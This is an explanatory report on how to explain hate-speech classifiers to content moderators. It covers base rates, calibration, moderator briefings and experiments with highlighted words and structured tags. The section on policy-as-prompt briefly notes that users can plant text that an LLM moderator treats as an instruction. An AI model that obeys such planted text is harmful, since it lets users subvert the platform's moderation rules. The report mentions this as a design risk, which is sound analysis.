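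This is the closest that any of these interview studies comes to engineers explaining a classifier to moderators. None of the researchers observed such a conversation, so we have to infer the rest from banks, hospitals and other workplaces. The curse of knowledge probably affects engineers at platforms too. Regular meetings may be harder to arrange there. A doctor who worked on a mortality model described giving feedback about every three weeks, but many moderators work for contractors in other countries and may never meet the engineers.

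Engineers may also struggle with the explanation tools, so an engineer who tells a moderator what the highlights mean may not be entirely sure. *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) reports on 18 practitioners who worked with text data at one large technology company. Their tasks varied, but they met nearly identical obstacles: formulating the problem, investigating models with other people, and working across teams that had no standard way of doing this. The researchers then showed early design ideas to seven practitioners and concluded that even self-described experts were "perpetual intermediates" who could benefit from regular teaching as they worked.

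### One comment, three colleagues

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that nobody can say whether a system is interpretable without saying who has to interpret it. They separate an explanation, which is the information a system provides, from an interpretation, which is the understanding a person gets from it. They then describe six roles:

- creators build or own the system;
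- operators give it inputs and receive its outputs;
- executors make decisions based on those outputs;
- decision-subjects live with the decisions;
- data-subjects are the people whose personal data went into training;
- examiners audit or investigate the system.

The paper has no example about moderation, but its bank loan example is similar. A customer-facing employee receives the model's output and tells the applicant the decision, but senior staff have already decided what to do with each kind of output. The paper therefore counts the senior staff as executors and the employee as an operator. On a platform, the policy writer who decides what breaks the rules would be an executor, and the engineer would be a creator. The moderator would be an operator when she only applies the rules, and also an executor when she can use her own judgement.

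Each of them needs to know something different about the comment with the boat.

| | What they have to decide | An explanation that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Whether to change the classifier | "Boat" raised the score more than any other word, and also raises it in harmless comments about ferries |
| Policy writer | Whether to change the rule or the threshold | Many of the comments flagged under this rule criticise immigration policy without attacking anyone |
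| Moderator | Whether this comment breaks the rule | Flags on comments about immigration are often wrong, so check whether "them" means refugees |

The engineer's explanation could mislead the moderator. If she learns that the score came mostly from the word "boat", she may conclude that the flag is wrong and leave the comment up. But a classifier can reach the right label for a bad reason, and the comment may still be a call to exclude refugees. The policy writer needs to see a pattern across many flags, because one comment can't show whether a rule is too broad.

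Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object that roles are too crude a way to group people. Hong and colleagues' "consumers", for example, could include both a doctor and a patient, who need very different explanations. Suresh and colleagues instead describe people by what they know and, separately, by what they are trying to do. Knowledge can be formal (theory learned through study), instrumental (skill in using tools) or personal (lived experience). Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject area of the data, or the wider social setting.

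By this standard, two moderators in the same queue may need different help. One may remember "We're full" as the slogan of a local campaign against refugees, but need to hear that a score of 0.83 doesn't measure how hateful the comment is. Her colleague may understand probabilities but need someone to explain the slogan, having never heard it.

The framework also separates needs from job titles. The moderator who knows the slogan may spot an error that no engineer would recognise, so moderators have to explain things to engineers as well, even though people tend to think of debugging as the engineer's job. Suresh and colleagues used their framework to describe the people in 58 papers on interpretability and found distinctions that simple roles missed. This shows that the framework can describe people's needs in detail, but neither framework comes with a test of whether people decide better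 when someone adapts the explanation to them.

### When the classifier follows a written policy

The table applies to older classifiers, which engineers usually had to retrain if a policy writer wanted them to behave differently. In an approach called policy-as-prompt, an LLM works from the written policy instead. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable model that takes a developer's written policy and returns a label with an explanation. The policy writer can now read the classifier's instructions and change them by editing a sentence.

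The policy writer still can't tell from her instructions what the LLM will do, because its training also shapes how it applies them. Her policy is often only one layer in what Neumann and colleagues call a prompt stack, in which the model developer's instructions take priority over those of the companies that use the model. A user can also write a post containing text that the LLM treats as an instruction. Neumann and colleagues conclude that a prompt alone can't guarantee how a model will behave. Their position paper relies on earlier research and reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how often a well-written policy fails. A particular model might follow a particular policy very well, but the policy writer would have to test it to know.

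Suppose she adds the sentence "Do not flag opinions on immigration policy" so that the LLM stops flagging comments such as "The government should accept fewer refugees." The LLM might then also stop flagging the comment about the boat, or even an open demand to deport everyone from a certain country. To find out, she could run the old and new prompts on the same 1,000 comments, whose correct labels are known. If 45 labels change from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong, the classifier makes 30 fewer mistakes overall, but the moderators need to know what the 15 new mistakes have in common.

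She should then reword the new sentence without changing its meaning and run the test again. If another 20 labels change, and far fewer change when she repeats the same prompt, the results depend on her wording in a way that nobody could have seen by reading the policy. Neumann and colleagues recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis. Everyone on the policy team can read the prompt, but they can't calculate a label from it. This is in a sense the reverse of the situation in the Dutch police, where officers never saw the coefficients that could have explained every score.

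Having the policy writer write the prompt changes who does the interpreting. In Hong and colleagues' terms, she used to be a breaker, who checked a model somebody else had built. Now she is also a builder, and somebody else should check her work.

The change also affects what moderators read. Neumann and colleagues point out that policy specialists have traditionally tested and adjusted guidelines with moderators, which helped people understand the rules they had to apply. With policy-as-prompt, specialists write for a model and may reword rules to prevent it from misreading them. A platform could keep separate versions for the model and for people, but the two could become inconsistent. A moderator might then be right to overrule a label under her guidelines, even though the LLM had applied its own version correctly. In volunteer-run communities, some moderators may also keep the prompt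 secret so that people can't get around it, which prevents members from reading the model's instructions.

Testing a prompt takes skills that many policy staff don't have. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports on six-hour workshops with 43 experts from industry, civil society and academia in trust and safety, the field concerned with protecting people from harm online. The researchers, most of whom work at Google, conclude that there is a significant barrier between the technical expertise needed to develop prompts and fine-tune models and the subject expertise of trust-and-safety analysts. They were writing about investigations, such as tracing a network of scammers, rather than moderation queues. But the same gap would matter to a policy writer who can edit a prompt and doesn't know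 how to design a fair test of it. Kelley and colleagues recommend that organisations develop their own subject and policy experts to review experiments with generative AI.

Some participants worried about what would happen to people with this subject expertise. One expert on hate and harassment said that easy cases help train moderators, and that teams work out their norms by discussing those cases. If an LLM handles them, new moderators will have fewer chances to learn. Another expert feared that managers would fire people after seeing cheap software catch the obvious hate speech while expensive staff puzzled over posts that might not be hateful. The policy writer would then have fewer colleagues who could tell her what went wrong with her 15 comments.

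## Telling moderators what a hate-speech classifier gets wrong

Once analysts know where a classifier goes wrong, someone has to explain it to moderators in terms they can apply to the next post. For example, a hypothetical hate-speech classifier screens a platform's 1,000,000 daily posts, 5,000 of which break the rule. It flags 80% of those 5,000 and 1% of the other 995,000. If the platform chose a stricter threshold, the classifier would flag 60% of the violating posts and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

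| | Lower threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts flagged (of 5,000) | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Harmless posts flagged (of 995,000) | 9,950 | 995 |
| Posts in the queue | 13,950 | 3,995 |
| Share of flags that are right | 29% | 75% |
| Violating posts missed | 1,000 | 2,000 |

### Why most of the flags are wrong

At the lower threshold, wrong flags outnumber right ones by more than two to one, which may seem odd for a classifier that flags only one harmless post in 100. The reason is the base rate, the share of all posts that break the rule. There are 199 harmless posts for every violating one, so 1% of the harmless posts is a larger number than 80% of the violating ones. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the share of violating posts that the classifier flags and *f* the share of harmless posts that it flags, then:

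share of flags that are right = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Here, the share of flags that are correct is 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.00995), or about 29%. In a community where 5% of posts break the rule, the same classifier with the same error rates would be right on 81% of its flags. A moderator who moves from one queue to the other therefore needs a new briefing.

The lower threshold catches 1,000 more violations but adds 9,955 posts to the queue, so moderators read about ten more posts for each additional violation. That may be worthwhile for threats but not for mild insults. Moderators should know when the threshold changes. Otherwise, they may think the classifier has broken when the platform has decided to catch more violations.

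An engineer could truthfully call this classifier 99% accurate, since it gets 989,050 of the 1,000,000 posts right. But 985,050 of those are harmless posts that it left alone and moderators never see. Because so few posts are hateful, even a program that never flagged anything would be 99.5% accurate. A moderator who hears "99% accurate" may well conclude, wrongly, that 99 flags in 100 are right.

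Real classifiers have the same problem. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained a toxicity classifier on comments from news sites and tested it on 4,000 more. It was 94% accurate, yet 118 of its 314 flags were wrong and it missed 120 of the 316 toxic comments. Calling every comment harmless would have been 92% accurate. About 8% of the test comments were toxic. On a platform where only 0.5% were toxic, the same error rates would mean that only about 9% of flags were right.

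### What a score of 0.8 means

If the lower threshold is a score of 0.7 and the stricter one is 0.9, subtracting one column of the table from the other shows that 9,955 posts score between them, of which 1,000 break the rule. So only about 10% of posts with scores around 0.8 are violations, and a moderator who reads 0.8 as "80% likely" expects eight times as many as she will find. The overall figure of 29% combines this low rate with a much higher one above 0.9, where three in four flags are correct.

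Engineers call a classifier calibrated if its scores match the actual share of posts that are violations. (This is a different sense of the word from Lee and See's calibrated trust.) A common cause of poor calibration is a training set whose base rate differs from the platform's. Suppose 15% of the training posts broke the rule. With the same error rates, 100,000 training posts would include 3,000 violating and 765 harmless ones with scores between 0.7 and 0.9. About 80% of the posts in that range would be violations, so the scores fit the training data even though they are wrong for the platform.

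Engineers can correct this by having people label a sample of recent posts and replacing each score with the share of violations among posts with similar scores. A moderator would then see "About 1 in 10 posts like this break the rule" instead of "0.8". Recalibration makes the number more accurate, but it usually leaves the order of the posts unchanged, so the classifier is no better at separating violating posts from harmless ones.

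High scores can badly mislead moderators when the material differs from the classifier's training data. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, trained a toxicity model on Wikipedia comments and applied it to Reddit. Only 58% of the Reddit comments it scored above 0.93 were toxic.

### Turning the figures into instructions

A moderator can't tell from averages which flags to doubt. Suppose the analysts also know that 20,000 of the harmless posts quote slurs, for example to report abuse, and that the classifier flags 10% of them at the lower threshold. These posts are 2% of the harmless ones, but they account for 2,000 of the 9,950 wrong flags, or a fifth.

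The analysts can't yet tell moderators whether flags on posts quoting slurs are usually wrong. The 10% applies only to harmless posts, and a moderator doesn't know whether a post is harmless until she has decided. The analysts also need to count the posts that quote slurs and do violate the rules, perhaps because the author agrees with the person quoted. If there are 500 of these and the classifier flags 400, then 400 of the 2,400 flags on posts quoting slurs are right, or 17%, compared with 31% of all other flags. Moderators would have reason to doubt these flags more than the rest, but if they dismissed them all, 400 violating posts would stay up.

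The briefing for the lower threshold might therefore look like this.

| What the analysts found | What to tell moderators |
|---|---|
| 29% of flags are right | "About 3 in 10 posts in this queue break the rule, so expect to overrule most flags." |
| 10% of posts scoring 0.7–0.9 break the rule, and 75% of those above 0.9 | "A score of 0.8 doesn't mean 80%. About 1 in 10 of these posts breaks the rule. Above 0.9, it's about 3 in 4." |
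| The classifier misses 1,000 of 5,000 violations | "The classifier misses 1 violation in 5. If a user reports a post that has no flag, judge it as carefully as any other." |
| A fifth of wrong flags are on harmless posts that quote slurs | "If the post quotes a slur, check whether the author is attacking someone or reporting what someone else said." |

Telling moderators only the figure in the first row can do harm. A moderator who overruled every flag would be right 71% of the time but would leave up all 4,000 violations that the classifier had caught. Moderators can learn from the figure that they will often disagree with the classifier, but they still have to read each post to know whether to overrule the flag.

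### When the briefing goes out of date

Drift is a change over time that makes a classifier's past results a poor guide to its present ones. For example, users might replace a slur with a code word, so that the classifier catches 60% of violations instead of 80%. At the lower threshold, the queue would hold 3,000 correct flags and 9,950 wrong ones, so 23% of the flags would be correct instead of 29%. Moderators could easily fail to notice, because they wouldn't see the 1,000 additional violations that the classifier misses.

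The share of flags that are right can also change because the posts change, even if the classifier gets no worse. If violations doubled to 10,000 after a violent event, about 45% of flags would be right, and moderators who still expected 29% might overrule too many of them.

To measure what the classifier misses, people have to read posts it didn't flag. This is slow because only about one in 1,000 unflagged posts breaks the rule. Reading mostly posts that scored just below the threshold would turn up more violations than reading at random, but could miss posts with a new code word that barely affects the score. User reports help find those posts. The briefing should include its date, the classifier's version and the threshold, so that moderators can tell when it no longer applies.

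Moving a classifier to a new site can have the same effect as drift. Lai and colleagues' model had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 0.8 on Wikipedia but about 0.6 on Reddit. When they tried a version of the model in a Reddit community, the moderators asked them to shut it down because it flagged too many harmless comments.

### Warning people about weak spots

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports the experiment closest to this kind of briefing. A behaviour description is a short statement of how an AI performs on a certain type of case, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The researchers recruited 225 crowdworkers for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, one group worked alone, another saw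 an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers along with descriptions for cases of two types the AI handled poorly.

The AI was simulated, so the researchers could decide where it failed. Each participant judged 30 cases, 20 of them ordinary and five from each of two groups on which the AI was designed to do poorly. It was right on 19 of the ordinary cases, two in one weak group and one in the other. In the hotel task, the weak groups were reviews under 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks.

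On reviews and birds, people with the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone. They were not more accurate on satellite images, where people were about 90% accurate without help. The descriptions didn't significantly raise overall accuracy in any task compared with showing the AI's answers alone, though with about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

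The results for the weak groups are more informative. The AI often confused woodpeckers, and people who saw only its answers did worse on them than people without the AI. The descriptions removed this harm. On fake reviews, the descriptions made no measurable difference in either weak group, even though there were only two possible answers and participants could have done well by reversing the AI's. If the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues think the descriptions probably didn't give people enough to act on. A description like "Flags on posts that quote slurs are right 17% of the time" could fail in the same way, so the briefing also needs to tell moderators what to check.

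The descriptions made no clear difference to how much people said they trusted the AI, as with the highlighted words in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment. They also didn't change how helpful people found it or whether they would use it again.

### Letting people write the rules

Lai and colleagues tested a different approach they call conditional delegation, in which people decide in advance when to trust a model instead of judging each post. Under a typical rule, the system reports a comment if it contains a certain word and the model predicts that the comment is toxic. Participants searched for a word, looked at the comments containing it, and decided whether to add the word to their rules.

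The experiment had 240 crowdworkers, half working with Wikipedia comments and half with Reddit comments. Some saw only the model's labels, some saw the labels and highlighted words in each comment, and some saw both plus a list of the 15 words that most often drove the model's predictions. A comparison group never saw the model and wrote simple keyword rules that reported every comment containing a given word.

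On both sites, the model's reports were more precise with participants' rules than without them. Some good rules used surprisingly ordinary words. On Wikipedia, "you" worked well because the model could often distinguish attacks on someone from harmless uses of the word. But these rules cover only comments that contain the chosen words, so a platform would need another way to handle the rest.

Conditional delegation beat simple keyword rules on Wikipedia but not on Reddit, where the model was weaker and some words were so abusive that reporting every comment containing them worked well. On Reddit, people who saw the list of 15 words wrote rules that were, as a set, less precise than those of people who saw only the model's labels. The list did help people write rules faster, so measuring only speed would have missed the loss of precision.

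Lai and colleagues suggest that the list led people to pick common words that weren't reliable signs of abuse, such as one swear word. That can't be the whole explanation, because 58.6% of participants chose this word with the list and the same share chose it when they saw only labels. Still, the list described what the model relied on, and participants needed to know where the model was right.

### Teaching with practice cases

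A trainer can also let people make mistakes and learn from them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, tested an automated version of this training. Their algorithm looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. An LLM describes each group, then revises the description after seeing counterexamples. In a lesson, the learner judges one case from the group and finds out whether she and the AI were right. She then sees the description, a recommendation to use or ignore the AI, and more examples. At the end she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

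Written descriptions seem to matter. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, participants had to describe the groups on their own, and only half did so accurately. Those who did performed significantly better than the rest.

In the main test, about 50 people in each condition tried to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs. People with the AI but no lessons were 77.2% accurate, slightly below the AI alone (79.0%). With the lessons they reached 82.6%, a significant improvement. People whose lessons used another algorithm's groups, with practice and feedback but no descriptions, reached 80.4%, which was not significantly better than no lessons.

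The lessons did not improve accuracy in the second test, which used multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and answers from GPT-3.5. Accuracy was 75.0% without lessons and 74.4% with them. It was 69.8% when people saw recommendations during the task but had no lessons, though this drop could be chance (p = 0.10 after correction for multiple comparisons). Mozannar and colleagues think the lessons may not have helped because people were much less accurate than the AI, scoring 52.8% on their own, and because GPT-3.5's explanations often showed that its answers were uncertain.

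Everyone in these comparisons, including people who had no lessons, first read a card with basic facts about the AI, so the study can't show whether the card itself helped. The traffic-light card gave the AI's accuracy as 62% for pictures with one to four traffic lights and 86% for pictures with none. Someone still checking whether a picture contains a traffic light can't tell which figure applies. A moderation briefing could easily repeat this flaw. Moderators need categories they can recognise before they decide, such as "quotes a slur".

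Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons had failed on the academic questions. They first used two measures to check whether GPT-3.5's mistakes formed patterns worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in a group. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. In the invented queue, posts that quote slurs are a pattern worth teaching by these measures, because they account for 20% of wrong flags and their error ratio is 2,000 / 400 = 5, twice the ratio of about 2.5 for the whole queue.

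GPT-3.5's mistakes did form large enough patterns, but the 2023 algorithm described them poorly. Its descriptions never averaged above 3.25 on a 1-to-5 scale of how well they matched known patterns. Giving an LLM the wrong answers and asking what they had in common often worked better. Stringham and colleagues note that descriptions scoring 3 often omit something important and can mislead learners. An analyst should therefore check an LLM's summary of a classifier's errors against new posts before putting it in a briefing.

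They also thought the original study had measured the wrong thing, because someone may learn that the AI is bad at a subject and still be unable to answer the question herself. So they asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, before and after teaching. Eighteen became better at anticipating the AI's failures. The test had no comparison group and used the same questions both times, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing them again.

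The teaching also made people worse at anticipating failures on some topics. On questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they matched the questions to descriptions that didn't fit. A moderator could make the same mistake by treating any post with quotation marks as a harmless quotation. Practice cases should therefore include posts that look like a known type of classifier error but do break the rule.

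None of these experiments tested professional moderators, who see far more posts and know the rules better than crowdworkers. A platform could run a trial by giving the briefing to a random half of its moderators and adding posts whose correct label is already settled to everyone's queue. It could then count how many correct flags each half accepted and how many wrong ones each overruled.

### What EU law requires

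The EU's AI Act requires something close to this briefing for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, the provider must make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and must supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and overrule it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

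These duties don't generally apply to content moderation, because it isn't one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The list does include software that monitors and evaluates workers, so a system that rates moderators' performance could be high-risk even if the classifier they correct is not. As the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a 2026 amendment postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into products covered by EU safety law now apply from 2 August 2028.

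The Digital Services Act applies to moderation, but the relevant duties are mostly towards users and the public. When a platform removes or restricts a post, Article 17 generally requires it to tell the user why the post breaks the law or the platform's rules, and whether it used automated means. Article 20 requires platforms to give users a way to complain and to have appropriately qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints, rather than leave them to automated systems alone.

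Article 42 requires very large platforms to publish how many people moderate in each official EU language, and their qualifications, training and support. The platforms must also report indicators of their automated systems' accuracy for each language. But none of these three articles expressly requires a platform to tell its moderators how often the flags in their queue are wrong, or on what kinds of posts.

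## Highlighted words and policy tags: tests with crowdworkers and Snapchat moderators

A briefing covers a classifier's record over thousands of posts, but a moderator decides about one post at a time. An interface can help by highlighting the words that raised the classifier's score or, in a structured explanation, by tagging the words that meet part of the rule. Highlights and tags can look similar on screen. Researchers have mostly tested them on crowdworkers, but one experiment at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, used professional moderators.

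### How software chooses the words to highlight

One way to measure how much a word matters is to delete it and score the post again. In an invented example, "We're full. Send them back on the boat they came in on" scores 0.83, and the software scores it again without "boat", without "them" and without either word.

| Version of the comment | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.83 |
| Without "boat" | 0.45 |
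| Without "them" | 0.70 |
| Without either | 0.40 |

Deleting "boat" lowers the score by 0.38 if "them" is still there and by 0.30 if it isn't, so the average, 0.34, is the share assigned to "boat". Deleting "them" lowers the score by 0.13 if "boat" is still there and by 0.05 if it isn't, which gives "them" a share of 0.09. The two shares add up to 0.43, the difference between the score for the full comment and the score for the comment without either word. An interface would shade "boat" heavily and "them" lightly. SHAP, a widely used technique, divides up scores on this principle.

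A comment of 12 words has 4,096 versions of this kind. LIME, the technique behind the highlights in the hotel-review experiment, scores a random sample of them and finds the formula that fits the results best:

score ≈ c + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each *z* is 1 if a word is present and 0 if the software has deleted it, and each *w* is that word's share. Versions that keep most of the comment get more weight. Because the sample is random, two runs can highlight different words, which may be what the data scientist in finance had noticed. The formula also gives each word a single share, even though "boat" mattered more in the example when "them" was present.

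Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, built the highlighting into the classifier instead. One neural network selects words from a comment, and another scores the comment from those words alone. The remaining words can affect the score only by influencing the selection, so the highlights are faithful in a fairly strong sense. Each word is either highlighted or not, with no shades in between. When the classifier rates a comment as harmless, it usually highlights nothing.

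### Crowdworkers and a classifier that was often wrong

Carton, Mei and Resnick tested whether highlights help people catch such a classifier's mistakes. They first had 54 crowdworkers give their personal opinions on whether 96 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages were toxic. Then they asked 480 other crowdworkers to predict what share of the first group had called each comment toxic: less than a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more. Each of the 480 judged 48 comments and earned a five-cent bonus for every correct answer. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

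The researchers picked comments on which the classifier was right only half the time, so that people would have errors to catch. Measured against the newly collected opinions, its accuracy was even lower, at 37.5%. In the instructions, the researchers warned people that the classifier was "not entirely reliable".

Six groups of 80 people took part. "Partial" highlights kept only the most telling passage in a comment. "Keyword" highlights came from a separate, simpler model that marked the same words as toxic wherever they appeared.

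| What people saw beside the comment | Accuracy | Agreement with classifier | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments judged toxic | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.16 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.75 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.87 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 9.95 |
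| Prediction and partial highlights | 52.6% | 51.9% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.65 |
| Prediction and keyword highlights | 51.8% | 53.1% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.88 |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of five percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit, but all five groups with help scored slightly below the group without any. Seeing the classifier's prediction made people agree with it more often, so they became more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The highlights did not help them tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

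The highlights did change which mistakes people made. Among people who saw no prediction, highlights raised the share of toxic comments they missed from 27.6% to 35.3% and lowered the share of harmless comments they judged toxic from 17.9% to 13.3%. Both changes were significant. Carton and colleagues think people concentrated on the highlighted words and overlooked problems in the rest of the comment. With highlights, people also tended to agree less with predictions that a comment was toxic and more with predictions that it was harmless, even though comments predicted to be harmless typically had no words highlighted.

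This matters when moderators review posts that the classifier didn't flag, for instance because a user reported them. If an interface shows highlights on every post, a moderator may take unhighlighted text as a sign that there is no violation.

The clearest benefit of highlights was that they saved time. People took longer when they saw a prediction, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion, and highlights removed this delay. After the researchers excluded 22 people with very low accuracy, the delay was no longer quite significant (p = .067), but the time highlights saved still was. Carton and colleagues suggest that leaving out explanations may sometimes be better if time isn't a concern, since people then have to work through any disagreement with the prediction themselves.

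The keyword highlights did about as well as the full ones, although they described a different model from the one that made the prediction. So whether the highlights were faithful made no measurable difference to decisions in this experiment. Perhaps people used them only to find the rude words, which any list of rude words would help them do. The test was not very sensitive, though, because the classifier labelled about half the comments harmless, and those had little or no highlighting in any version.

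Finding the rude words is rarely the hard part of judging a comment. Carton and colleagues suspect that people could find the offensive phrases on their own but struggled to predict how others would take them. Similarly, highlighting "boat" doesn't help a moderator decide whether the commenter is demanding that refugees leave.

Highlights may make the work less unpleasant. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, asked 283 people recruited online to judge 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate, half of them wrongly. Scores on a questionnaire about negative feelings rose during the task by 1.70 points for people with LIME highlights and by 3.42 for people without explanations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that highlights let people judge from a few words without taking in the whole insult. If so, reading this way could also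 produce the omissions that Carton and colleagues found. But people with highlights took longer than people without explanations, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they skipped text. Nguyen and colleagues report no gain in accuracy from highlights over no explanation.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried counterfactual explanations, which show a slightly edited version of the tweet that the classifier would no longer flag. People who saw these became more likely to agree with biased statements about Asians than people who saw no explanation. One edit removed only a hashtag and left a crude insult to Chinese people in place. The researchers think such edits may have led people to think the remaining insults were acceptable.

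### Twenty-five moderators at Snap

Moderators know their platform's rules and apply them all day, so they may use explanations differently from crowdworkers. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) recruited 25 Snapchat moderators, none of them new hires, to judge 2,400 English posts each. Each moderator saw 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with the text of the rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with structured explanations.

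The paper calls the rule text a generic explanation because it is the same for every post that breaks the rule. For the post "immigrants are parasites", the generic explanation would be a passage about dehumanising comparisons with insects. The structured explanation tags "immigrants" as the target and the protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as the dehumanising comparison.

The posts came from PLEAD, a public collection of 3,535 posts that people had already tagged by hand. Calabrese and colleagues used these human tags, with some errors added on purpose, instead of a classifier's output. The best available model for writing such tags had an F1 score of only about 53%, and they feared that wrong explanations would hide any benefit from correct ones.

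| Share of posts | Does the post break the rule? | Explanation, where shown |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Yes | Correct |
| 10% | Yes | Wrong, for example naming the wrong target |
| 10% | No | Wrong, because it presents the post as a violation |

The researchers edited the wrong tags by hand to make the errors believable. In one post, the writer plans to travel everywhere with a trans boyfriend except to Muslim countries, which the post calls "full of terrorists". The wrong tags marked the boyfriend as the target. Another post reads "Women like me are scum? Shut up". The correct tags marked "Shut up" as a rejection of the insult, and the wrong tags omitted this.

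Moderators spent 18.14 seconds per post on average, but individual averages without explanations ranged from 6.58 to 45.03 seconds. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that accounted for each moderator's usual pace and the length of the post. Tags saved 1.34 seconds (±0.32) per post, or 7.4% of the average. The rule text made a difference of 0.02 seconds, which was not statistically significant (p = .94).

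Saving 1.34 seconds per post would let an average moderator get through about 214 posts an hour instead of 198. The result for the rule text is also useful, because showing moderators the relevant rule is a popular idea. Kath and colleagues, for example, write that LLMs can spare moderators mental effort by pointing out the policy clauses that apply. That may be true for new moderators or for volunteers with a long list of community rules. The Snap moderators, however, already knew the rules. Afterwards, only 8% reported using the rule text consistently, while 80% said they looked at it when in doubt and 12% said they ignored it.

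### Did practice make them faster?

With tags, nine of the 25 moderators were significantly faster than without explanations, 13 showed no clear change and three were slower. All three who slowed down had started the experiment with the tagged posts. Calabrese and colleagues suspect that moderators needed time to get used to the material, since 48% said the posts differed from their usual work in slang or topic. One of the three slower moderators said afterwards that they had ignored the tags, so something else probably slowed this person down.

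Of the nine moderators who started with tags, three got slower, two got faster and four didn't change, so the results don't show that tags slow people down when they come first. Practice makes the individual results hard to interpret. A moderator who saw the tags last may have sped up simply because she had already judged 1,600 similar posts.

Practice is less likely to explain the average time saving. Nine moderators began with tags and eight with untagged posts, so slow starts should have counted slightly against the tags. Eight moderators began with the rule text, so it had about the same chance to benefit from practice as the tags did, but it saved no time.

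### Accuracy and wrong explanations

The moderators sped up without becoming less accurate. Their accuracy without explanations ranged from 73.13% to 92.13%, and neither the tags nor the rule text changed it significantly. Calabrese and colleagues also found no significant change when they looked separately at harmless posts and at violating posts with wrong explanations.

If a post breaks the rule but the tags name the wrong target, a moderator who trusts the tags completely still makes the right decision, so only the harmless posts show whether tags lead moderators to remove posts wrongly. Each moderator judged 80 harmless posts in each setting, which gave about 2,000 judgements, so the test would probably have detected a fall in accuracy of five points or more.

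However, the correct answers came mostly from the people who had labelled PLEAD, and platforms normally treat their own moderators as the authority, so some of the moderators' "errors" may have been reasonable disagreements. The experiment also didn't measure trust or calculate the two reliance ratios, and it can't show whether moderators followed the tags appropriately.

Of the 25 moderators, 21 (84%) preferred the tags, two preferred the rule text and two had no preference, although only 36% were measurably faster with the tags and accuracy stayed the same. They complained that some tags were wrong and that they sometimes still had to read the whole post for context. In their normal work, they said, slang, unfamiliar words or symbols and missing cultural context made them unsure. Labelling a phrase as a threat doesn't help much if the moderator has never seen the phrase before. Calabrese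 and colleagues suggest adding free-text explanations for such posts, which might improve accuracy but not speed.

### What happens when the tags are worse

Nine in ten posts in the experiment broke the rule, and four in five came with correct tags. At the lower threshold, only 29% of posts in the previous section's hypothetical queue broke the rule. Most tags in that queue would wrongly mark harmless posts as violations, and moderators would have to reject them repeatedly.

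The time saving could also disappear if more of the explanations were wrong. Calabrese and colleagues report an average saving of 1.34 seconds, but don't give separate times for right and wrong explanations. If each wrong explanation slowed a moderator by two seconds, each correct one must have saved about 2.2 seconds, because 0.8 × 2.175 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.34. With half the explanations wrong, as the researchers feared with the model available to them, the average saving would then shrink to 0.09 seconds. It would be 0.84 seconds if wrong explanations didn't slow moderators at all, so a platform would want to measure how much they do before paying for tags.

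*Hate Explained* (Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025) tested tags from a model trained on posts that GPT-4o had tagged. Some tags identified the type of abuse, such as a threat or derogation, and others the group mentioned. The 100 participants came from Clickworker, a crowdwork site. The paper's appendix calls them professional moderators, but its description of the recruitment doesn't support this.

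People were 67% accurate without highlights, 79% with tags for the type of abuse and 68% with tags for the group a post was about. The classifier alone was about 70% accurate. When the software put the abuse tags on random words, accuracy was 66%, so the gain seems to have come from what the tags identified and not from the colours. Naming the group didn't help much, perhaps because readers can see who a post is about and are less sure whether it counts as abuse.

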